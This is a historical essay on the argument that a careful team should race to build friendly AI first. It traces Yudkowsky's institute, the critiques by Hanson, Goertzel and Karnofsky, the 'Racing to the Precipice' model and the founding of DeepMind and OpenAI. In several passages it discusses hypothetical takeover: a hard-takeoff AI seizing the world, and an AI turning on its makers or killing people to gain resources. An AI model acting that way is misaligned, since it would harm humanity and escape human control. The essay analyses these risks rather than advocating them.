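| Unanimous | Everybody | Giving up a technology completely | Impossible |

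Which kind of strategy can work for AI depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. A majoritarian strategy is enough if the first AI can't cause a catastrophe alone and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. In that case, researchers would copy each other's successes, and laws could require them to report how they kept their AIs friendly or penalise those whose machines did damage. Yudkowsky's view of regulation had softened since 2001, when he expected most of it to do more harm than good.

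If the first AI to pass some threshold determines the outcome, a local strategy carried out by one team could work, but it would be extremely difficult. The team would have to get Friendliness right on its first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. In the worst case, a single hostile AI could destroy humanity even if friendly AIs existed, and no AI could stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must turn up eventually.

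Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump in intelligence was the most likely case and planned for the difficult local strategy. If he was wrong, he expected that he could switch to a majoritarian strategy and that the technical work would still be useful. This is a sensible hedge for research on an AI's goals but a much worse one for a project to build the AI, because in a slow takeoff the project would add another competitor to a field that governments might otherwise have had time to organise.

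Yudkowsky didn't rule out global political change, but he thought it would be vastly harder to achieve than raising a hundred million dollars. By 2023, training a single leading model could cost about that much, and the price kept rising. A local strategy now requires a company with rich investors and something to offer them, which again raises Hibbard's worry about who would own the machines.

Yudkowsky also considered waiting until people had become more intelligent. In December 2002 he had offered his ideas on human enhancement to anyone willing to spend at least a hundred million dollars a year on it. In the chapter he said he would be pleased if enhanced humans built a Friendly AI before anyone else did, but he would not stop his own work in the hope that they would. If AI turned out to be easier than enhancement, "the wait could be fatal". A participant in the later forum debate *relitigating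 the race to build friendly ai* proposed producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. This plan partly avoids Yudkowsky's objection, but it would need the kind of political success he thought so hard to achieve.

By 2010 the institute's tone had changed, though its main conclusion had not. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged Joy's proposal for worldwide restrictions, but thought such a treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give competitors. They therefore put their main effort into promoting Friendly AI. They did not estimate how much a poorly enforced treaty might slow AI development, which matters if the extra time is useful. They also suspected that AI needed new ideas more than faster hardware. If so, the timeline in the 2004 essay was less reliable than Yudkowsky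 had made it sound, and there was less reason to hurry.

They said the institute was too small to do all the necessary research and hoped to get others started on it. Their topics included ways for countries to cooperate and avoid an arms race, which might be won by whoever was "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". The race argument rests on the same fear, but here it was a reason to study how to prevent the race. Yudkowsky had not given up on building. In October 2013 he said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it", according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a grant-maker's record of a discussion.

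### What the institute did with its time

The institute built no AI between 2000 and 2008. It came closest to producing its own software with Flare, a programming language it had hoped to use for a seed AI. It opened the project to volunteers in July 2001, but they never finished a usable language.

Most of the Singularity Institute's output was theory, and not all of it was about safety. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper on how to design a mind. By his own account, he finished it less than four months before he changed his mind. Work on the design continued after that. In May 2004 the Institute told supporters that a more advanced version was "close to completion", while a great deal remained to be done on Friendliness. By then safety was clearly the larger part of the job, whatever he had estimated in 2001.

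The same bulletin contains the strictest promise of the period. The institute would not start any project that might threaten human survival until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity, so theory had to come first. But the institute also said that it was close enough to begin forming a development team to produce the world's first AGI. This recruiting was new, and the team had two confirmed members so far, one of them Yudkowsky. The institute's answers to common questions still included the advice that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", though that line may have been left over from earlier years.

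The institute was very short of money. Supporters gave roughly $9,000 in March and April 2004, $7,000 of it from one person. Donations were coming in at about half the rate the *Plan* had called for in 2000. The institute was trying to raise up to $20,000, half of it from matching donors, to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. Yudkowsky also charged members of his mailing list who wanted to argue about what kind of world his proposed AI would create. They had to donate $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

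Lack of money probably explains most of the institute's inaction before 2002, when it was asking for funds to start writing code. Its later inaction looks more like deliberate restraint. The institute asked donors to pay for theory, though having a program to show them would have made fundraising easier. In 2008, four years after the bulletin had described the team as nearly ready to form, Yudkowsky wrote that his past failures had "prevented me from writing code as yet". He had been wrong about how soon the theory would be done, but he had kept to the rule of finishing it before writing code.

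The institute did more to bring AI closer by encouraging other people. It put some of its effort into warnings, and in 2004 it timed a website for the release of the film *I, Robot* to explain why Asimov's laws would not make a machine moral. But from 2006 its Singularity Summits gave researchers who wanted to build AGI a respectable audience. In 2008 it helped fund the launch of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post that September, Goertzel said he was glad that somebody was working on the theory but doubted that theory alone would produce a big breakthrough. He suggested, with a wink, that the OpenCog team might get there first by practical means.

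The institute's stated aims were accelerationist until about 2002, and its recruiting and some of its grants remained so for years afterwards. Its own technical work probably did not bring AI noticeably closer, since neither OpenCog nor Yudkowsky's designs led to the systems of the 2020s. If the institute sped anything up, it did so by convincing ambitious people that AGI was possible and that it mattered enormously who built it.

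## 2008–2013: Critics and a mathematical model test the argument

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson agreed that the race argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but doubted that the first powerful AI would take over the world.

### Can one team leave the rest behind?

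Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to build better tools and keep the improvements secret until they can take over most industries at once. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to an amazed audience. Yet these tools never made the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

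Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better computer tools made Engelbart's team only slightly better at designing tools. He argued that an AI that redesigned its own mind would, by contrast, directly improve its ability to design.

They also disagreed about what makes an AI capable. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the huge stock of knowledge a mind needs, and expected developers who shared content to improve together. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the basic design of the mind, and thought that AIs with different architectures would find it hard to share what they had learned. Hanson replied that one project could get far ahead of the rest only if it found many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. He thought even that was nowhere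 near enough, and he saw no sign of such a series in AI research.

Hanson's prediction of how close the race would be has held up better so far. Companies trained the leading language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and no company has kept a decisive lead. But Hanson also called the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design "pure fantasy". That idea fits these models better than it fits Cyc, the project he admired, whose staff wrote out common-sense knowledge by hand.

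Hanson found it hardest to believe that an AI could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in under a week, before other teams could react. After he and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, he wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that he still thought it "quite unlikely" that one team could take over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky wasn't much worried about large competitors. In the forum post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a puzzled writer quotes him as saying in that debate that when the government tries to develop AI, what happens "is nothing", though he allowed that this might change.

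### Total tech wars

Hanson also thought that talking about AI as a race could do harm. He argued that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe competition over it as a total war in which their side must never share anything or tolerate much dissent. If enough people believe this description, they make it true. He noted that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

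Yudkowsky replied that the shape of the technology matters more than how people describe it. He distinguished three cases:

- Progress is smooth, and nobody can pull far ahead even by keeping secrets.
- Progress is steep, and one developer can come to dominate if developers keep secrets but not if they share.
- Progress has cliffs, and a single discovery can give one developer the option of taking over even if everyone has shared everything until then.

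He thought that beliefs about a race could be self-fulfilling only in the steep case. He thought nanotechnology was such a case, but that AI had cliffs. He also disliked the word "war" for a project that had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". He pointed out that he had designed his plan for the AI's goals partly so that well-meaning teams would have no reason to fight.

Hanson answered that telling the world you are building an AI that will take it over sounds like a declaration of war. He compared the builder to a person who announces that he is about to step on an ant and has badly underestimated what the ant can do. If AIs can't take over easily, such announcements could start a serious conflict for nothing. This danger of the race argument is greatest if Yudkowsky was wrong about the cliffs, and in 2008 nobody could show whether he was.

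Hanson suggested that rival projects could buy shares in each other, so that each would gain from the other's success. When Yudkowsky said he worried much more about an AI turning on its makers than about rivalry between teams, Hanson replied that in that case the main danger was overconfident project leaders. If all the leaders understood the problem, he argued, they would isolate their AIs, test them and slow down. Yudkowsky thought this would fail without new mathematics, because tests on an early version of an AI would reveal little about one that had rewritten itself many times. Hanson then asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince other researchers that the problem was that hard, since they would then work on it too and wait for a solution.

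Yudkowsky had already granted that publicising the danger would help up to a point. But his objection to testing is a reason to do the mathematics, which a team can do without trying to build the first AI.

### Goertzel and learning by building

Ben Goertzel denied that a carelessly built AI would probably be disastrous. By 2010 he and the institute had drifted apart, and people influenced by its ideas were telling him they hoped his OpenCog project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He responded in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who makes progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

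Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from things he had heard:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level.
- A takeoff that starts from anything short of a provably Friendly design will probably end badly for humans.

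He found only the first of these reasonably plausible. Human values had changed a great deal over time, and they seemed fairly robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, which he expected to happen gradually. He was more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early systems.

He also doubted that anybody could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the currently accepted laws of physics, and it requires first turning the everyday idea of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

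Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Scientists would study how they behaved and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) presented this sort of approach as an alternative to both holding AGI back and developing it recklessly.

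Readers discussed the essay on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky, in a thread called *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One argued that a very intelligent AI would cooperate with people because it would gain more from trading with them indefinitely than from seizing what they have once. Others pointed out that trading with a weaker partner is better than ignoring them, but may not be better than taking them apart and using the pieces to build a better partner. This objection answers the argument from trade, but it doesn't show that a typical AGI project would produce an AI that would take people apart.

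Developers have since done roughly what Goertzel recommended, and they have learned a lot from studying real systems. The weak part of his plan is the last step, in which humanity would be free to pause once it had the evidence. In the same essay, he called AGI "near-inevitable" and said the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. By the time early AGIs exist, their owners will be making money from them, so a pause should be harder than before.

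Goertzel also wanted to build AGI quickly, though for different reasons. He thought people might not survive the century's other technologies without it, and he joked that anyone who avoided building it because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma".

### Karnofsky and the institute's fitness

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute. Most of his objections concerned whether a careful team could make its AI safe and whether the institute's team was capable of such work.

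He imagined that the institute had built an AGI and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument that it was Friendly. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He quoted a LessWrong comment about cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice. If he was right, a team with a 20% chance of winning the race would improve the odds of a good outcome by less than two percentage points, even if its rivals had no chance of achieving one.

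Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build AI as a tool than as an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to you, and you decide whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. A very capable tool could help people solve the problem of safe agents, which might make any theory written beforehand useless. He thought the institute encouraged people to build agents, so its work would increase the danger if it had any effect, but he considered it much more likely to have none.

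Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that programmers reckless enough to do this wouldn't stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, because it would slow them down. He thought the appropriate response would be security measures to prevent them from launching unsafe agents. His answer raises a serious problem for the hope of spreading the theory to other projects, since the projects that most need it are the least likely to use it. But Karnofsky was too optimistic about tools. Chatbots were at first fairly similar to the tools he described, and companies then competed to turn them into agents.

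Karnofsky's doubts about the institute were harder to dismiss. It hoped to build a superintelligence before anyone else, yet it had few impressive achievements or endorsements, published little, and spent much of its time on popular writing and training in rational thinking. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky also suspected that its best-known supporters didn't share its views. The investor Peter Thiel seemed to him to favour faster innovation in general.

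Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, agreed that some of the complaints were correct, especially about its past competence, and that the institute had never clearly answered the rest. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he said the institute was hiring a bookkeeper. Yudkowsky wrote there that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, only at finding the right mathematical problems. Karnofsky replied that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team needed to be.

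A reader defended the institute with the race argument, but that argument requires the institute to have a reasonable chance of succeeding, which Karnofsky doubted. Muehlhauser thought a ban was unworkable because AI research needs only "a few computers", and because inspectors would have to recognise dangerous code before anyone had written any.

The best evidence in the institute's favour was its influence on other developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and a supporter of the institute, told Karnofsky in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011) that Google's lead AGI developer, Moshe Looks, had urged his colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky. By October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's record, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI, and his colleagues were running workshops. An organisation of the institute's size could do such work well without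 being the first to build AGI.

### Racing to the precipice

These critics said little about how other teams would react if a careful team joined the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this problem mathematically. Carl Shulman had warned in 2008 that a team could easily misuse the case for cutting its precautions.

Several teams are racing to build the first AI:

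- Each of the *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others.

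A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. If *µ* is 10, a team gains very little by taking fewer precautions.

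The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Take two teams, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose neither knows how capable anyone is. If both choose the same safety level, *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it also loses 0.005, because its AI is slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At a safety level of 0.9 the gain is 0.009, so the team does better by lowering its level, while at 0.3 the gain is only 0.003, so it does better by raising it. The two effects balance at 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

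This leaves both teams worse off. Each has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, but would have a 50% chance if both took full precautions, and neither team can ensure that both do. In general, the equilibrium safety level is *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then with the same values, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.25. The stronger team wins with a score of 0.4 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

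If both capabilities are public, the stronger team needs to reduce safety only enough that the weaker team has nothing to gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The stronger team leads by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and scores 0.5. The weaker team could match that score only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain if it won. The stronger team therefore wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. With less enmity, it could choose a higher safety level, because the weaker team would have less to gain by overtaking it.

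Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Knowing about capabilities never makes a disaster less likely in this model, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were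 close to having no such knowledge, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid a destructive race by treating a careful rival's success as equal to his own, which is an enmity of 0 in the model. Very low enmity removes the danger when no team knows any team's capability, or when every team knows them all. But if there are two teams, each team knows just its own capability, and *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster falls only to about a third as enmity approaches 0. A team that took more precautions would sometimes lose to a weaker team that took fewer, so even a team with almost no selfish motive keeps racing.

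### Adding a careful team

The model mainly tests the premise that a careful team can join the race without making it much more dangerous. It assumes that somebody will finish, that the first AI decides the outcome and that skipping precautions causes disasters. The parameter *µ* reflects how much precautions set a team back. In 2001 Yudkowsky estimated that they would set a team back only a little, which corresponds to a high *µ*, where a race is fairly safe.

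All the teams in the model have the same motives, however, so none of them is the careful team of the race argument, but one can be added. With two teams that know nobody's capability, and *µ* and *e* both 1, the chance of a good outcome is 50%. If a third team joins and competes as the others do, every team's safety level drops to a third, and the chance of a good outcome falls to 33%. If the third team instead insists on full precautions, it wins less than 4% of the time. The other two lower their safety levels from 50% to about 48%, which cancels almost all the benefit of the careful team's occasional wins, so the chance of a good outcome stays at about 50%.

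In this version, a careful team of ordinary ability does harm if it competes on its rivals' terms and almost no good if it refuses. It would probably have to be much more capable than its rivals to make a real difference.

The paper lists several simplifications in its model. Teams might have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, or be unsure how safe their own AI is. They might also adjust to one another over time, but the model covers only the equilibrium. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all.

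The paper recommended merging teams, building trust between them and favouring kinds of AI research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Hanson's idea of buying shares in rivals would fit this advice, since it lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used the model to study a promise by firms to share extremely large profits.

### What later models change

The finding about information changes when teams can agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. If either gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Evenly matched firms can keep to a pause if they are only slightly past the safe point, but race if they are far past it. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier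 AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain in models of this kind. A firm that can't see what its rival is doing can't tell whether it has paused. Secrecy may therefore help teams that have no hope of an agreement but hurt those that want one. Armstrong and colleagues had noted in 2013 that secrecy could hinder trust.

The same summary supports the earlier result about the number of competitors, citing a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

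*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that being behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. This resembles the 2013 case in which weak teams take the most risks, and suggests that a careful team may not stay careful if it starts to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour Trap" that can arise when rivals hold different beliefs about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition draws people and AI systems away from safety research, so a race may reduce both knowledge about safety and how much of it teams use.

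*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) questions whether anybody has to build powerful AI at all. In its model, each of two countries can choose a moratorium, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to prefer one. Its main example assumes that racing is only 85% safe. If two evenly matched countries have both paused, and a disaster is worth nothing to either, breaking the pause would be worthwhile only if a safe defeat were worth at least 30% less than a safe victory, even if breaking it guaranteed victory. If breaking it gave a 70% chance of victory, a safe defeat would have to be worth about 53% less. But these thresholds depend on how dangerous leaders believe racing is. A country that thought racing was 98% safe, and was sure of winning, would break the pause if a safe defeat were worth just over 4% less than a safe victory.

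## 2010–2018: The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2008 Shane Legg told Yudkowsky that somebody would probably build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it friendly. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind in London to build powerful AI. His co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI, largely because they didn't want Google to build powerful AI first.

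### What Legg expected

*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described the last slide of a talk Legg gave in London on Halloween 2009. Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and that researchers would understand both deep neural networks and how brains learn from reward. Many groups would be building brain-like AIs, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. An algorithm that was almost human-level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer. He thought there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

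This was a good forecast, apart from the sudden jump. Wood could think of only two responses. One was to move researchers into Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard, and the other was to assume AGI would take longer, which he called reckless.

In a blog post that year, Legg wrote that he thought the Singularity Institute was betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that". He wanted instead an organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, and once a team started to make serious progress, the priority would become making that team's design as safe as possible.

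This plan addresses the objection that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing what it looks like. But it leaves most of the safety work until the end, when rivals are likely to be close behind and a delay would do the most harm, so it requires a team with a comfortable lead.

In a 2011 interview Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance that a badly made system would wipe out humanity within about a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He didn't think anybody had a good estimate, but the risk was still his biggest worry for the century. The case for racing is weaker at the low end of that range, where even a team that was certain to win and perfectly safe could reduce the risk by only five percentage points, rather than fifty. Legg also worried that if companies and governments came to take the danger seriously, they might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

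TIME reported that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told the magazine that the conversations made her worry about her children's future. Finding people to work on safety was harder. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that DeepMind's first safety researcher would only do it part-time because he feared it would damage his career. Legg also thought DeepMind had sped up AI, though he found it hard to say what would have happened without the company.

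### Thiel, Tallinn and the sale to Google

The Singularity Institute helped DeepMind find its first large investor. According to an account carried by LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Peter Thiel at the institute's annual conference, which Thiel funded. He then went to a party at Thiel's house, planning to interest him with chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) recounts that Hassabis told Thiel the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same nominal value. Thiel, a keen player, was interested enough to hear about the company, and he invested.

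Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-creator who supported the institute, also invested in DeepMind. By his own account, his fund skipped the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, which gave him little power over what DeepMind did.

Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be the first to develop AGI. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026) describes this hope as central to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company. A *Book review* on LessWrong adds that Hassabis hoped a single team would develop AGI without a race. A lone team could spend as long as it liked on the last and most dangerous steps. This is probably the safest form of the race argument, but it only works while nobody else tries to build AGI. DeepMind could not stop others from trying, and each of its impressive results gave them a reason to.

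DeepMind also needed money and computers. Google bought it for a reported $400 million in January 2014, after Musk had tried to buy it. The founders asked Google to set up an ethics board and to keep the technology out of military use. In the LessWrong discussion *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, one reader doubted that anybody could enforce such terms against Google's lawyers. Another had asked Legg for a follow-up to his 2011 interview, but Legg told them DeepMind wasn't talking to the media.

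The sceptic was mostly right. The board reportedly met only once, and The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know* describes DeepMind's attempts to secure independent oversight as a series of failures. Hibbard had predicted in 2003 that wealthy organisations would get hold of whatever well-meaning researchers invented. DeepMind's researchers sold their work to such an organisation, on conditions that depended on the buyer's goodwill. By June 2026 Hassabis was warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and asking for regulation, at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

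### Altman's email

In early 2015 Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, published two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought it could kill people without hating them, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He compared this to the way people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm.

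In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called for government regulation. He proposed that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers with no outside connection, and a person would have to approve each round of a system's self-improvement. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman system seemed very important. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build in the rules he wanted that system to follow. He also dismissed the worry that regulation would hand the lead to another country, because he thought American companies were so far ahead that a little regulation wouldn't matter.

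On 25 May he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought it could recruit many of the fifty best people in the field. A nonprofit would own the technology on the world's behalf, while the staff would be paid as they would at a successful startup.

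This is the race argument in two sentences, without most of its premises. Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google, or why his own team would be safer. He promised to support all regulation, but in June he suggested holding back a public letter on the subject until the new lab was under way. In the same message he proposed a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. These five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious.

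We know about these messages because Musk later sued, alleging that Altman and others had deceived him into backing a nonprofit that they then turned into a business. When the trial opened in April 2026, a legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) doubted that Musk could show fraud unless somebody had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit arm. The jury decided that he had sued too late, and he said he would appeal. Neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether he was right, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, so the verdict doesn't settle what the founders' motives were. The exhibits, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) collected, are better evidence of those motives than anything the founders said in public, but they are incomplete. Each side released what helped its case, and the founders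 also talked in person and by phone.

### Many AIs or one

OpenAI's public argument differed from the one in Altman's email. At the launch in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and can contain the few who aren't. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, so OpenAI would spread the technology as widely as possible.

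This contradicts the race argument's premise that the first system decides the future. If many AIs of similar strength will keep each other in check, it hardly matters whether Google builds the first one. But telling everyone how to build AI is dangerous if the first system can overpower the rest.

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made the second point with a story in which anyone can build an atomic bomb as easily as a Model T. The authorities worry that one country might monopolise the weapon, so they post instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. The essay also questioned the fear of a villain with a superintelligence, because anyone who could use one would have solved the problem of controlling it, which would be wonderful news. Yudkowsky had given Hibbard much the same answer in 2003.

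When somebody sent Musk the essay, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues within the hour. He accepted its argument that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for now, if only for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

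Less than a month after OpenAI's launch, its founders privately held a view much closer to Yudkowsky's than to the one they had publicized. Yudkowsky had also moved from planning an open project in 2000 to planning a closed one by 2001.

### Afraid of a careful lab

Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, hadn't taken AI safety seriously enough in their late-night conversations. His emails from the time focus more on Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that within two or three years, DeepMind would have a more than 10% chance each year of creating a superhuman mind.

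Yudkowsky had feared people who didn't think about safety, but DeepMind had a founder who called AI his biggest worry for the century, investors from the Singularity Institute's circle, and a promised ethics board. OpenAI's founders raced against it anyway, and a few years later some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic.

The formula for joining a race shows why this weakens the argument. If the leading lab is fairly careful and has a 40% chance of building AI safely, a team with a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance of building it safely raises the overall chance of safe AI only to 42% by joining. If the added competition lowers the leader's chance of building safely by more than 2.5 percentage points, joining makes safe AI less likely.

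One could still argue for joining the race on the grounds that a safe AI in the wrong hands would also be a disaster. OpenAI's founders seem to have believed this. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. But Musk was demanding control of the for-profit company they were planning, and they told him it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" himself. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

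People who fear that a rival will use AI to become a dictator are not reassured if that rival understands safety, because competence makes a dictator more dangerous. They also can no longer count a careful rival's success as their own, which was Yudkowsky's early safeguard. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is high enmity, which leads teams to take more risks. Anyone can come under the same suspicion, and within two years of OpenAI's launch, its founders were applying the argument to one another.

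The feared rival also changed easily. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead in AI by 2030, and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed "100%" and proposed that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and then a government project at some unknown date.

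### The price of staying in

The race was becoming expensive. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that a university lab could once compete with Google because a large cluster let Google run more experiments, but not bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of chips, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

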